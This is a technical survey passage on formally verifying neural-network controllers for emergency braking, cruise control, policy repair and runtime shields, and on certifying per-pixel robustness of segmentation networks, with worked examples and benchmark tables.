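A car that is 50 metres from an obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s and decelerating at 3 m/s², would hit it after (20 − 10)/3 = 3.3 seconds. If the car decelerates at 5 m/s², the number under the square root is negative, which means that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle and the time to collision (TTC) is infinite. Tran and colleagues use the inverse, 1/TTC, which is 0 in that case.

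The property requires the time to collision to be longer than τ(v), the time the car needs to stop from speed v under full braking. The estimate τ(v) = v/12.5 comes from the car's full-braking behaviour at different speeds and corresponds to a steady deceleration of 12.5 m/s². The car travels ½vτ = v²/25 metres before it stops. At 20 m/s, τ is 1.6 seconds, so the car in the example with 3.3 seconds left satisfies the property.

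A car that satisfies the property can always stop in time. Over the next τ seconds, a car that keeps its current acceleration travels at least as far as one that brakes fully, and the fully braking car travels v²/25 metres. If the car wouldn't reach the obstacle in that time at its current acceleration, the obstacle must be more than v²/25 metres away. The property is stricter than necessary when the car isn't braking. At constant speed, for example, it requires a distance of v²/12.5 metres, twice the stopping distance under full braking.

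Time to collision isn't linear in the state, but it is easy to bound here because its inverse rises when the distance falls and when the speed or the acceleration rises. Given separate ranges for the three quantities, the inverse is highest at the shortest distance, the highest speed and the weakest braking, so a sound check doesn't need a solver to find the global maximum. Tran and colleagues used such ranges and compared the highest inverse with 1/τ at the highest speed. For the initial set above, they proved the property for 60 steps, or 4 seconds.

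### A proof that ends before the car stops

The plotted run took 128 steps to stop, so a 60-step proof covers less than half of a typical stop. Tran and colleagues chose 60 because it is twice the 30 steps needed to stop from 25 m/s under full braking, but the policy brakes much more gently.

Proving only "no collision" over 50 steps would have little value, because a car that starts 90 metres away at 26 m/s and never brakes covers only 87 metres in that time and would pass. The chosen property rules this car out after 21 steps, when the distance falls below the 54 metres required at that speed. The policy therefore has to slow the car within the 50 steps, and full braking from the last step could still prevent a crash.

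This guarantee is useful if a driver or a backup system can apply the full brakes at that point, but it doesn't show that the policy itself would brake hard enough afterwards. At two seconds per step, the over-approximate method would have taken less than five minutes for all 128 steps, provided the sets stayed tight.

### Certified initial speeds

Tran and colleagues then ran the speed search described in the previous section on nine ranges of distance between 10 and 100 metres, with each proof covering 50 steps. The physical limit is the highest speed, v, from which full braking can stop the car within distance d, given by v² = 25d. The table gives this limit for the shortest distance in each range, although the study considered speeds only up to 35 m/s.

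| Initial distance | Highest certified speed | Full-braking limit at the near end |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s | 15.8 m/s |
| 20–30 m | 7 m/s | 22.4 m/s |
| 30–40 m | 8 m/s | 27.4 m/s |
| 40–50 m | 10 m/s | 31.6 m/s |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s | 35.4 m/s |
| 60–70 m | 19 m/s | 38.7 m/s |
| 70–80 m | 21 m/s | 41.8 m/s |
| 80–90 m | 24 m/s | 44.7 m/s |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s | 47.4 m/s |

The certified speed is about a quarter of the physical limit at 10 metres and just over half of it at 90 metres. A car at 4 m/s needs 0.64 metres to stop under full braking, so the certificate for the nearest range is very conservative. The training may explain part of this. Every episode began about 100 metres away, so training covered short distances only near the end of a stop, when the car was already slow.

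The certified limit for the farthest range is 26 m/s (93.6 km/h), and nearly two thirds of the speeds used in training are above it. This gap matters for the policy's intended use, although the table doesn't show that higher speeds are dangerous, and Tran and colleagues report no counterexamples above the certified speeds.

Two later studies of emergency braking had different aims. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) uses almost the same set-up, with a DDPG policy trained in CARLA to stop the car 1 to 3 metres from the obstacle. But it tests a detector for manipulated inputs and uses the policy only to simulate the control loop. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) includes the obstacle detector in the analysis. Its rule-based controller chooses between no braking,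 light braking and maximum braking, partly based on time to collision. The car doesn't brake when the detector misses the obstacle, so safety depends on how often that happens, and the analysis uses probabilities instead of covering every case.

### Cruise control with four networks

In the cruise control study, a car with a set speed of 30 m/s follows another in the same lane and measures the lead car's distance and relative speed by radar. Tran and colleagues trained four networks to replace a model-predictive controller, which chooses each action by predicting the cars' motion and solving an optimisation problem. The networks are therefore not reinforcement learning policies.

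The plant has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. Each car's acceleration γ follows the equation

dγ/dt = −2γ + 2a − 0.0001v²,

where a is the commanded acceleration. The last term, for friction, makes the plant nonlinear, so the verifier uses CORA for the motion between control actions. The network sets a new command every 0.1 seconds.

The lead car starts 90 to 110 metres along the road, travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The following car starts at 10 to 11 metres, travelling at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead driver then brakes with a command of −2. For the next 5 seconds, the gap between the cars must be at least 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the following car's speed in m/s. At 30 m/s, this is 52 metres. Tran and colleagues split the lead car's range of starting positions into ten 2-metre intervals and verified each separately.

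| Network (layers × neurons) | Lead positions proved safe | Unknown | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 92–110 m | 90–92 m | 38 min |
| 5 × 20 | 90–110 m | none | 51 min |
| 7 × 20 | 96–110 m | 90–96 m | 80 min |
| 10 × 20 | 100–110 m | 90–100 m | 7.7 h |

Only the 5 × 20 network was provably safe over the whole range. The largest network took nine times as long, and half of its results were unknown. Random simulations produced no violations for any of the four networks when the lead car started anywhere from 70 to 110 metres, but produced violations for all four when it started from 65 to 70 metres.

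Tran and colleagues conclude that large networks are not necessarily good candidates for keeping the system safe. The equations suggest a different reading, because a following car that never braked would still keep the required distance for 5 seconds. In that time the lead car slows to about 23 m/s and covers about 139 metres. A following car that held its speed of 30.2 m/s would cover 151 metres, so the gap would shrink by 12 metres. The smallest initial gap is 79 metres, which would leave 67 metres, well above the required 52. The gap would become too small only after six to seven seconds.

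The scenario therefore doesn't require the network to brake. With the lead car at 98 to 100 metres, holding the speed would leave at least 75 metres, 23 more than necessary, yet the largest network's result was still unknown. Since simulation found no violation either, the computed sets were probably far too wide. The plant analysis uses only the range of the actions, so a network that responds more sharply to small changes in the state can make the sets spread faster, even if it drives safely. The larger networks are thus harder to verify, but the results don't show that they are less safe.

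The networks caused the violations from 65 to 70 metres by braking too weakly. The gap there starts as low as 54 metres, just above the requirement, but a car that copied the lead car's braking from the start would still have passed, because its gap would have kept growing while the required distance shrank.

### Harder braking and later proofs

Tran and colleagues returned to cruise control in their 2020 tool paper with a scenario that does require braking. The lead driver brakes with a command of −5, and the initial gap is only 59 to 62 metres. They again used a 5 × 20 network, with two versions of the plant. In the linear version, which leaves out the friction term, the car was provably safe when the lead car started at 27 to 30 m/s and unsafe when it started at 24 to 27 m/s. In the nonlinear version, the car was unsafe at every speed they tried, including 29 to 30 m/s.

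They call this result surprising and attribute it to the mismatch between the nonlinear plant and the linear one used in training. But friction slows a car at 30 m/s by less than 0.05 m/s² and acts on both cars, so by itself it changes the gap by less than half a metre in 5 seconds. Either the proofs for the linear plant had very little margin, or the network reacted strongly to the small change, or something else differed between the two analyses. In each case, the proof for one plant was no guide to the safety of an almost identical one.

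The 2019 scenario has since become a standard benchmark in the closed-loop competition, with a 5 × 20 network and the same initial ranges. JuliaReach's documentation page, *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, gives the same equations, including the friction term. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) records that all five tools proved the benchmark safe in 2025. NNV, the toolbox from the original study, took 27 seconds, compared with 51 minutes for the ten pieces in 2019. Part of that gain comes from hardware, since the competition ran on a 64-core server. On the same server, CORA took 3.1 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.5 and JuliaReach 0.6. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same times for these three tools. The benchmark still uses the gentle braking command of −2, so a car that holds its speed would also pass.

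## Training and repairing policies so that they can be verified

When a closed-loop analysis ends in "unknown", simulation or a more precise analysis may still settle the question. If neither does, or if the analysis finds a real violation, the designer has to change the policy or restrict its actions.

Retraining a policy that has failed verification can cause new failures elsewhere, and ordinary training doesn't make a policy easier to verify. Several research groups have therefore used reachable sets to train, repair and operate policies.

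### Verification in the loop

*Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains a controller to steer a system into a goal region within a fixed time without entering a forbidden region. The verifier computes the current controller's reachable set, and training uses two scores calculated from that set. The safety score is the squared distance between the set and the forbidden region or, if they overlap, the negative of the overlap's size. The goal score is the size of the set's overlap with the goal region or, if they don't overlap, the negative of the squared distance between them.

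For example, suppose the reachable positions run from 0 to 5, the goal from 4.5 to 5.5, and the forbidden region starts at 6. The safety score is 1 and the goal score is 0.5. If a change to the controller extends the set to 5.3, the goal score rises to 0.8 but the safety score falls to 0.49. Training maximises a weighted sum of the two:

1. Shift the controller's parameters by a small amount p, first in one direction and then in the other.
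2. Compute the reachable set and the scores for both versions.
3. Divide the difference in each score by 2p to estimate its slope.
4. Adjust the parameters to improve the scores, and repeat until both are positive.
5. Split the initial set into pieces, verify each one, and keep those from which the system provably reaches the goal.

The last step is necessary because a reachable set can overlap the goal even if some of its states never get there.

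In the cruise control test, a car approaches a slower one and must keep a gap of more than 120, then settle to the slower car's speed at a gap of 145 to 155. Training took about 62 updates and ended with a proof that covered the whole initial set. DDPG, the reinforcement learning method from the braking study, took about 13,600 updates. Its controller was safe in 99.8% of 500 simulations, but the verifier returned "unknown".

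The two counts aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues tuned a linear controller with only two parameters, whereas DDPG trained a ten-neuron network because it had failed to learn a linear controller. Each of the 62 updates also required two reachability analyses. The property is fairly weak, since the car only has to pass through the goal region. With the published coefficients, the car would eventually settle at a gap of about 156, just outside that region.

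The network trained for a nonlinear oscillator had just two hidden neurons. Each update took 86 seconds, and a typical run took about 79 minutes. A more precise analysis took 115 seconds per update but needed fewer updates, so the total time was about the same. In one version, the final proof covered only 60% of the initial set.

The method can also fail to start. When Wang and colleagues tried a neural network for cruise control over 75 steps, the sets became so large that small parameter changes might not affect them, so the method had no gradient to follow. They had to use a network for the first six steps and a linear controller afterwards.

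*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) bounds the reachable sets with CROWN, the linear bound propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, and differentiates the bounds directly to get gradients for training. Training on the oscillator took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that estimated gradients numerically. The earlier method did poorly on a unicycle model with two obstacles, while the new one trained a network with three hidden layers that provably avoids both.

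Designers can also train a policy so that its proof holds for all time, by penalising movement between successive reachable sets late in the run. In one experiment, the set for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22, so once the vehicle is in the step 22 set, it can never leave. But these penalties don't guarantee that training will succeed, and the finished policy still has to pass verification.

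Graphics processors have since made this kind of training practical for larger systems. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) computed reachable sets over 100 steps for six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, in 0.2 seconds. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. In training experiments, penalising large reachable sets made the sets much smaller and performance only slightly worse. Long horizons remain difficult. In a test with horizons up to five times as long, 42% of the single-quadrotor analyses produced infinitely large sets, and splitting the initial sets reduced this to 24%.

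### Training on sets of observations

A policy that reacts strongly to small measurement errors is hard to verify, because a small set of observations produces a wide set of actions. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, penalise that width during training. They adapt DDPG, in which a critic estimates the future reward for each action:

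1. Put a box around the observed state that contains every observation within ε of it.
2. Pass the box through the policy as a zonotope, which gives a set of possible actions.
3. Apply the action at the centre of this set, and record the reward and the next state.
4. Update the critic, then adjust the policy to increase the critic's estimate for the central action and to shrink the set of actions.

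For a single action, the simpler version of the method maximises

Q(s, a) − (η/ε) · ln(width of the action set).

Q is the critic's estimate for the central action a in state s, and η sets the weight of the penalty. For the policy u = −kx, with x known to within 0.1, the action set has width 0.2k, so lowering k from 2 to 1 halves it. Lowering k also halves the policy's response to real changes in the state, which may reduce the reward.

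On quadrotor, pendulum and navigation tasks, Wendl and colleagues could verify the resulting policies for observation errors up to nine times as large as with other training methods. Training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary DDPG when sets were passed only through the actor, and four to five times as long when they were also passed through the critic. The actor-only version produces more cautious policies, and its quadrotor reaches the target height later. With little or no observation error, such a policy can receive less reward than an ordinary one.

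After set-based training, a separate closed-loop analysis still has to verify the policy, and for some systems no current tool can do this. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Wendl and colleagues could only test their policies with random noise and deliberate attacks.

### Repairing a trained controller

If a controller works well apart from a few failures, changing only the actions that cause those failures may be better than retraining it. This is difficult because the action responsible may come several steps before the failure.

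Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves v metres closer each step. Braking reduces v by 1 for the next step. At (d, v) = (7, 3), the controller coasts, which brings the car to (4, 3). It then brakes, but this is too late to avoid a crash, because the car reaches (1, 2) and the next step takes it into the wall. If the controller had braked at every step from (7, 3), the car would have passed through (4, 2) and (2, 1) and stopped at (1, 0), a metre from the wall.

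ReachECO, a procedure from Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, finds these earlier actions automatically. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid of cells and choose one action per cell. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that gradient descent can train but that run as circuits of small lookup tables. The verifier divides every set along the cell boundaries, so it knows the exact action for each piece and doesn't have to approximate the network. ReachECO then proceeds as follows:

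1. Compute the reachable set forwards until some piece leads to a forbidden state or to a state known to make failure unavoidable.
2. Search for other actions at that piece that keep the system safe up to the point of failure.
3. If there are none, go back one step and search again with one more step to cover.
4. Choose a single action for each affected cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, keeping close to the original controller.
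5. Change those cells and resume verification from the earliest step the change affects.

If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, the proof holds for the whole initial set and the chosen number of steps. It holds for all time if the reachable set stops growing. Kresse and colleagues also prove that the procedure always ends. ReachECO will find a repair if the verifier can confirm that some choice of actions is safe, the search includes those actions, and the solver in step 4 doesn't run out of time.

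In one experiment, a car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulations, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed verification.

It also certified three controllers for a spacecraft docking task based on a competition benchmark. In 2025, no tool could certify the benchmark's full initial region. The new proofs start from a larger region and run until docking, which took more than 850 steps. But they cover different controllers, chosen partly because they are easier to analyse, so the result doesn't solve the original benchmark. One controller needed no changes. Another had failed in 24% of simulations, and repairing it took about an hour and changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Its average reward rose from 3.00 to 3.06.

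The search is much faster if the designer can say in advance which states make failure unavoidable. On a small cruise control problem, verification and repair took 3 seconds with this information, compared with 163 seconds when ReachECO neither had it nor collected it during the search. On a larger version of the problem, repair with ReachECO changed about 8% of the controllers' behaviour, whereas fine-tuning on the failures that a verifier found changed 97%. All the test systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to larger ones the main challenge.

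### Correcting actions during operation

A runtime shield leaves the policy alone and checks each action before the system carries it out. Some shields replace an unsafe action with one from a backup controller, which may be very different from what the policy intended. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, instead use the closest action they can prove safe:

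1. From the current state, compute the reachable set for all available actions together, up to a short planning horizon.
2. Where this set meets an obstacle, work out which actions lead there.
3. If the policy's action is among them, find the nearest action that isn't.

Step 2 works because the reachable set keeps the action as a variable. Suppose a robot is 1.5 metres from a wall and can choose any speed u between 0 and 2 m/s for the next second. Write u = 1 + α, with α between −1 and 1. If disturbances can shift the robot by up to 0.1 metres, its position after one second is

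1 + α + 0.1β, where −1 ≤ β ≤ 1.

The policy controls α but not β, so the robot must stop short of the wall even when β = 1. This requires α ≤ 0.4, which means a speed of at most 1.4 m/s. If the policy selects 1.8 m/s, the shield reduces it to 1.4 m/s.

For nonlinear systems, Kochdumper and colleagues describe the sets with polynomial zonotopes. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the safe actions form separate regions, and the solver has to compare them. Replacing the curved sets with ordinary zonotopes saves time, but the shield then rejects some safe actions.

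In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the policy alone caused 10 collisions and reached its goal 1,907 times. With the shield, there were no collisions, and the car reached its goal 1,925 times. Finding a safe action took 0.043 seconds on average. The shield also worked on a physical model car, which hit an obstacle without it.

These corrections can be frequent. In a test with a quadrotor in a tunnel full of obstacles, the shield intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps, or 88%. A policy can learn to work with a shield if the shield is active during training. On another quadrotor task, a policy trained this way broke no safety rule during training and flew more smoothly than one shielded only after training. A policy that only lost reward for breaking the rules needed five times as many training steps and still broke them.

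### What each proof covers

| Procedure | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verification in the loop | the trained policy, for initial states that pass the final check | usually, what happens after the last step |
| Set-based reinforcement learning | nothing until a separate analysis succeeds, then the policy for the cases analysed | all other initial states and larger observation errors |
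| ReachECO | the repaired controller, for the initial set | later steps, unless the reachable set stops growing |
| Runtime shield | the policy and shield together, from the current state to the end of the plan | whether a safe action will still exist next time |

The shield never analyses the network, so it works with any policy, including one that has been retrained or is too large for current verifiers. A proof about the policy itself has to be redone after any retraining. But the shield needs an accurate model of the system, bounds on the measurement errors and enough computing power to finish in time. In the traffic tests, the plans cover only 0.8 seconds and assume that other drivers obey the traffic rules. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest guaranteeing safety indefinitely by adding a backup planner or requiring every plan to end with the system safely at rest.

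### Does training only suit the verifier?

One objection to training with a verifier is that the policy may adapt to the verifier's approximations without becoming safer. A sound verifier's proof would still hold, but training might reduce the policy's reward only to make it easier to analyse, or other tools might be unable to confirm the proof.

Chaudhury and colleagues trained two policies, penalising large computed sets more heavily in one than in the other. The vehicles behaved almost identically in simulation, but CROWN's bounds were much tighter for the policy with the heavier penalty. Training had therefore made that policy easier to verify without visibly changing its behaviour. This is harmless, and even useful if the system has to run a fast verifier during operation, but it means that a tighter bound isn't evidence of safer behaviour.

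Wendl and colleagues provide evidence that the benefit can extend to other tools. They tested four verifiers on the same navigation task, using one policy trained ordinarily and one trained with set-based training. The table shows how long each verifier needed for a proof.

| Policy | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 423 s | 130 s | no proof | no proof |
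| Set-based training | 2 s | 21 s | 4 s | 1,903 s |

The training used CORA's zonotopes, and CORA had the largest speedup, completing its proof about 210 times as fast. CROWN-Reach, which bounds networks differently, still became six times as fast, and the other two tools could verify only the set-based policy. This is strong evidence against the objection, though it comes from a single task.

The comparison with adversarial training is less conclusive. Policies trained against particular attacks did better under those attacks, but their guaranteed minimum reward was no higher than that of ordinarily trained policies. This minimum is computed from an over-approximation, so it can be low either because the policy is fragile or because the policy is hard to analyse.

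Repair raises the same question. Some of the 39 cells that ReachECO changed in the steering task lie where the simulated cars almost never went. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller had a rare fault there or the verifier's sets were too large.

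## Certifying a label for every pixel in segmentation networks

A segmentation network gives every pixel of an image a label, such as "road", "building" or "pedestrian" in a street scene. Its last layers produce one score per class for each pixel, and each pixel gets the class with the highest score. For an image of 128 × 128 pixels and 11 classes, the network produces 180,224 scores, according to *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for the NNV toolbox, while a classifier with the same classes produces 11.

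To prove that a classifier with 11 classes keeps its label, a verifier has to compare the correct class with the 10 others. Repeating this for every pixel of a 128 × 128 image takes 163,840 comparisons. If each comparison required an LP that took 0.01 seconds to solve, they would take about 27 minutes in total, on top of the time needed to propagate the set through the network. The final set also takes up more memory than in a classifier, where the feature maps, and therefore the generators, shrink towards the output. A segmentation network returns to full image size with 11 scores per pixel, so each generator has 180,224 entries, and 1,000 generators need about 1.4 GB.

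It is also less clear what the verifier should prove for a segmentation network than for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. Mislabeling one pixel at the edge of a car probably does no harm, but missing the 50 pixels of a distant pedestrian may cause an accident, even though more than 99% of the pixels are correct in both cases. Pal, Lee and Johnson (2023), in *Benchmark*, argue that the robustness property for classifiers doesn't apply directly to segmentation, because a whole cluster of pixels determines which object the system detects.

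### Layers that enlarge or widen

Many segmentation networks first shrink the image, so that each value summarises a larger area, and then enlarge it again, often with transposed convolution. For each input pixel, a transposed convolution layer multiplies the whole filter by the pixel's value and places this scaled copy in the output. The stride is the distance between neighbouring copies. The layer adds copies where they overlap.

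Take a row of two pixels, 1 + α and 2, and the filter (1, 2). With a stride of 2, the copies lie side by side:

(1 + α, 2 + 2α, 2, 4).

With a stride of 1, they overlap in the middle:

(1 + α, 4 + 2α, 4).

In both cases, the output is linear in the input pixels, so the rule for ordinary convolution applies and the result is exact. With a stride of 1, the centre (1, 2) becomes (1, 4, 4) and the generator (1, 0) becomes (1, 2, 0).

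Dilated convolution lets a filter cover a larger area without shrinking the image first. The filter skips pixels, so a 3 × 3 filter covers 5 × 5 pixels with a dilation factor of 2 and 9 × 9 with a factor of 4, but still has nine weights. NNV's street-scene examples combine the factors 1, 2 and 4. This layer is linear too, so its reachable set can be computed exactly. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) added both layers to the star-based method and was the first paper to verify the robustness of segmentation networks.

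The U-Net, a design common in medical imaging, also has skip connections, which attach a copy of an early layer's output to the output of a later one. This restores fine detail lost when the network shrank the image. Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, define the TensorStar, a star set of three-dimensional (voxel) images, and describe two ways to join the sets from the two layers. The later set usually has more weights, because the ReLU layers in between have added some. One method keeps the weights that both sets share and gives the earlier set zeros for the new ones, which preserves every relation between the two sets.

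Alternatively, it can rename the earlier set's weights and treat the two sets as unrelated. Suppose the early layer gives α and the later one −α, with α between −1 and 1, and the next convolution adds them. The true sum is always 0, but after renaming, the computed range is −2 to 2. Stuart and Duggirala sometimes rename because they can then drop generators that contain only zeros, which speeds up the array calculations.

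Few tools handle all these layers. NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers* compares 14 verifiers and lists only NNV and StarV as fully supporting segmentation networks, with possible or partial support in α,β-CROWN. The comparison omits Venus, which researchers extended to U-Nets in 2023.

### The labels a pixel can receive

After the last layer, the verifier has a set of score images with one channel per class. For each pixel, it finds every label that has the highest score in at least one of these images. These labels form the pixel-class reachable set. The search resembles max pooling, except that it compares the channels at one pixel instead of neighbouring pixels in one channel.

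Suppose the scores at one pixel are

- background: 3 + α
- digit 1: 2 − α
- digit 7: 1.5 + α

with α between −1 and 1. The background wins for most values of α, but digit 1 wins when α is below −0.5. Digit 7 never wins, because the background's score is always 1.5 higher for the same α, even though their separate ranges overlap. The pixel-class reachable set is {background, 1}.

The verifier can test a label exactly on a given star by using an LP to search for a single choice of weights that satisfies the predicate and makes that label's score at least as high as every other label's. If no such weights exist, the label is impossible on that star. Exact analysis may produce many stars, in which case the pixel's label set is the union of the labels found in each.

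Three verdicts follow for a pixel whose reference label is t:

- If t is the only label in the set, the pixel is robust.
- If t is not in the set, the pixel is non-robust. The network gives it a wrong label on every image in the input set.
- If the set contains t and other labels, the verdict depends on the method. Exact analysis has found an image that changes the label, so the pixel is non-robust. With an over-approximation, the other labels may come from the surplus, so the pixel is unknown.

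An over-approximation can prove a pixel non-robust only if the network mislabels that pixel for every image in the input set. Running a few images from the set through the network can show that some of the unknown pixels are non-robust.

### Three measures on a 4 × 4 image

Pal and colleagues summarise the verdicts in three numbers, following the 2021 paper. The robustness value is the percentage of pixels that are robust:

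RV = robust pixels / all pixels × 100%.

The robustness sensitivity is the number of output pixels without a proof for each input pixel attacked:

RS = (non-robust pixels + unknown pixels) / attacked pixels.

The third measure adapts intersection-over-union (IoU), the usual score for segmentation. For each label, IoU is the number of pixels that have the label in both the reference map and the map under attack, divided by the number that have it in at least one map. It is 1 if the two regions match and 0 if they don't overlap. Robust IoU is the average over all labels.

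Pal and colleagues give a worked example with a 4 × 4 image of the digit 1. The digit covers three pixels in the third column, and the other 13 are background. The attack can darken two background pixels from 254 to 253. Pal and colleagues assume, without running a network, that the attack causes two background pixels to be labeled as 7. The other 14 of the 16 pixels are robust, so the robustness value is 87.5%. Sensitivity is the number of pixels not proven robust divided by the number attacked, which is 2/2 = 1.

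For robust IoU, the background keeps 11 of its 13 pixels, so its IoU is 11/13. The digit 1 is unchanged and has an IoU of 1. The label 7 appears only in the map under attack, so its IoU is 0. The average is

(11/13 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.615.

For the same image, much depends on where the errors are. The first row of this table is the published example, and the other rows apply its formulas to different errors from the same two-pixel attack.

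| Labels changed | Robustness value | Sensitivity | Robust IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two background pixels become 7 | 87.5% | 1 | 0.615 |
| Two background pixels become 1 | 87.5% | 1 | 0.723 |
| Two digit pixels become background | 87.5% | 1 | 0.600 |
| All three digit pixels become background | 81.3% | 1.5 | 0.406 |

The robustness value is the same in the first three rows, although the digit loses most of its pixels in the third. Even when the digit disappears, more than 80% of the pixels are robust. Robust IoU falls further because it weights the digit and the much larger background equally. But it also falls sharply when a single stray pixel introduces a new label, since that label adds a zero to the average.

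Sensitivity measures the same damage as the robustness value but divides it by the size of the attack, so it can fall while the damage grows. For example, an attack on two pixels that affects two has a sensitivity of 1, while an attack on six that affects three has a sensitivity of 0.5. Sensitivity also has no natural upper limit, which makes it hard to set a requirement. In their example, Pal and colleagues require a robustness value of at least 90% and a robust IoU of at least 0.8, and the image fails both. For sensitivity, they give a limit of 100 in the text but 0.8 in the accompanying specification.

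### The 2023 benchmark

The benchmark has eight networks. Three label the pixels of MNIST images, which are 28 × 28 and contain one digit each. The other five label the pixels of M2NIST images, which are 64 × 84 and contain up to three digits that don't overlap. Some networks shrink the image a little or not at all, and others shrink it and then enlarge it again with transposed convolutions.

In ordinary testing, the weakest M2NIST network labels 96.6% of pixels correctly, but its mean IoU, which averages the overlap between predicted and true regions across classes, is only 0.62. Weighting each class by its number of pixels raises the IoU to 0.95, because most of each image is background.

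Pal and colleagues took 100 random digit images and darkened pixels brighter than 150 by one grey level, with a limit of one, two, three, four or five pixels per image. They used NNV's over-approximate star method and published results for the three MNIST networks, but none for M2NIST.

The average robustness value stayed above 99.985% throughout. Each image has 784 pixels, so on average fewer than 12 pixels per 100 images lacked a proof. The plots suggest that these pixels were all unknown rather than provably non-robust. Sensitivity was between about 0.01 and 0.03 and showed no steady trend as the number of attacked pixels grew.

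We can learn little about the networks from a robustness value this high, because the attack is so small. It changes at most five of 784 pixels, each by 1/255 of the brightness scale. Even if all five attacked pixels had changed label, the robustness value would still have been 99.4%. To lower it to 90%, the attack would have to affect 79 pixels, or about 16 for each pixel it darkens.

Robust IoU fell to about 0.97, a drop roughly 200 times as large. Robust IoU is the more informative of the two measures, but its averaging rule may explain much of the drop. An image with one digit has two labels. If one uncertain pixel counts as a third label with an IoU of 0, the image's average falls to about 0.67. Nine such images in 100 would be enough to lower the overall average to 0.97.

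These figures also measure stability rather than correctness. Pal and colleagues define robust pixels as those that keep their "correct" label, but they almost certainly used each network's own output on the undisturbed image as the reference. The three networks label only about 97% of pixels correctly on undisturbed test images, so they could hardly reach 99.985% on random images if every robust pixel had to match the true label. Measured against its own output, a network that labels every pixel as background has a robustness value of 100%.

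### Choosing what to prove

The strictest property requires every pixel to keep its label, so one uncertain pixel on the edge of an object is enough to prevent a proof. Requiring only a minimum robustness value, the share of pixels proven to keep their labels, allows some pixels to fail, but background pixels can then keep the value high even when a small object is lost. Later studies address this by counting only the relevant pixels or by testing how the rest of the system uses the segmentation map.

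Stuart and Duggirala measure fragility, which is the number of voxels whose label can change divided by the number of voxels labelled as organ. They trained a U-Net to find kidneys in scans reduced to 32 × 32 × 32 voxels. One disturbance they tested was beam hardening, an X-ray effect that darkens the centre of a scan. For one image, they darkened the centre of a single layer by 50 to 51 units, fading towards the edges. The network labels 75 voxels as kidney in the undisturbed scan. After 15 hours, the verifier had proved that 25 voxels get a wrong label and had left none undecided, so the fragility is 25/75, or 0.33. The robustness value for the same result would be 99.92%, because the scan has 32,768 voxels and nearly all of them are background.

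Stuart and Duggirala conclude that changing less than 3% of the voxels can cause the network to misclassify up to 20% of the kidney. Almost all of these errors are proven, since in the runs that finished, the verifier proved up to 41 voxels misclassified and left at most three undecided. Several runs with larger disturbances ran out of memory or had not finished after a week.

A user can also set a requirement for one class. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, do this for polyps, growths that the network must find in endoscopy images. They use the false negative rate, which is the share of true polyp pixels that the network misses. False alarms elsewhere in the image don't affect this rate.

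Massena and colleagues describe two ways to state such a requirement. A user can fix the size of the attack and ask how badly the network could perform, or fix the lowest acceptable performance and ask how large an attack would have to be to push the network down to it. They measure an attack's size as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.1 can change one pixel by 25.5 grey levels or 100 pixels by 2.55 levels each.

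For an attack of size 0.1, the verification guarantees only that the polyp network misses no more than 61% of polyp pixels on average, and for 0.3 no more than 87%. When attack sizes are averaged instead, an attacker needs at least 0.42 to make the network miss 70% of polyp pixels. A few very robust images can raise this average while others remain easy to attack, so it can sound more reassuring than it should. The minimum attack size across the images would show this.

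The method builds networks whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input. It derives a safe attack size for each pixel from the gap between the pixel's two highest scores, without computing reachable sets. The same limit also bounds how many pixels a single attack can change in an image. Suppose three pixels can change label only under attacks of at least 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08. An attack of 0.1 could change any one of them, so a pixel-by-pixel count treats all three as lost. But to change several pixels at once, the square of the attack size must be at least the sum of their squared thresholds. For all three, that sum is 0.0036 + 0.0049 + 0.0064 = 0.0149, which is more than 0.1² = 0.01, so the attack can change at most two.

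The robustness value has the same limitation as the pixel-by-pixel count. It counts a pixel as not robust if any image in the set changes its label, even if each image changes the label of only one pixel. The share of pixels that keep their labels in the worst single image can therefore be much higher than the robustness value, but never lower, as long as both use the same reference labels.

The same calculation works for any chosen group of pixels, such as those that form one car. A user can require that all but a fixed number of them keep their label. If the check compares labels with the network's own output, it doesn't need the true labels and can run during operation. On street scenes of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the check took about 0.1 seconds per image. For attacks of size 0.1, Massena and colleagues certified that an average of 81.8% of pixels keep their correct label.

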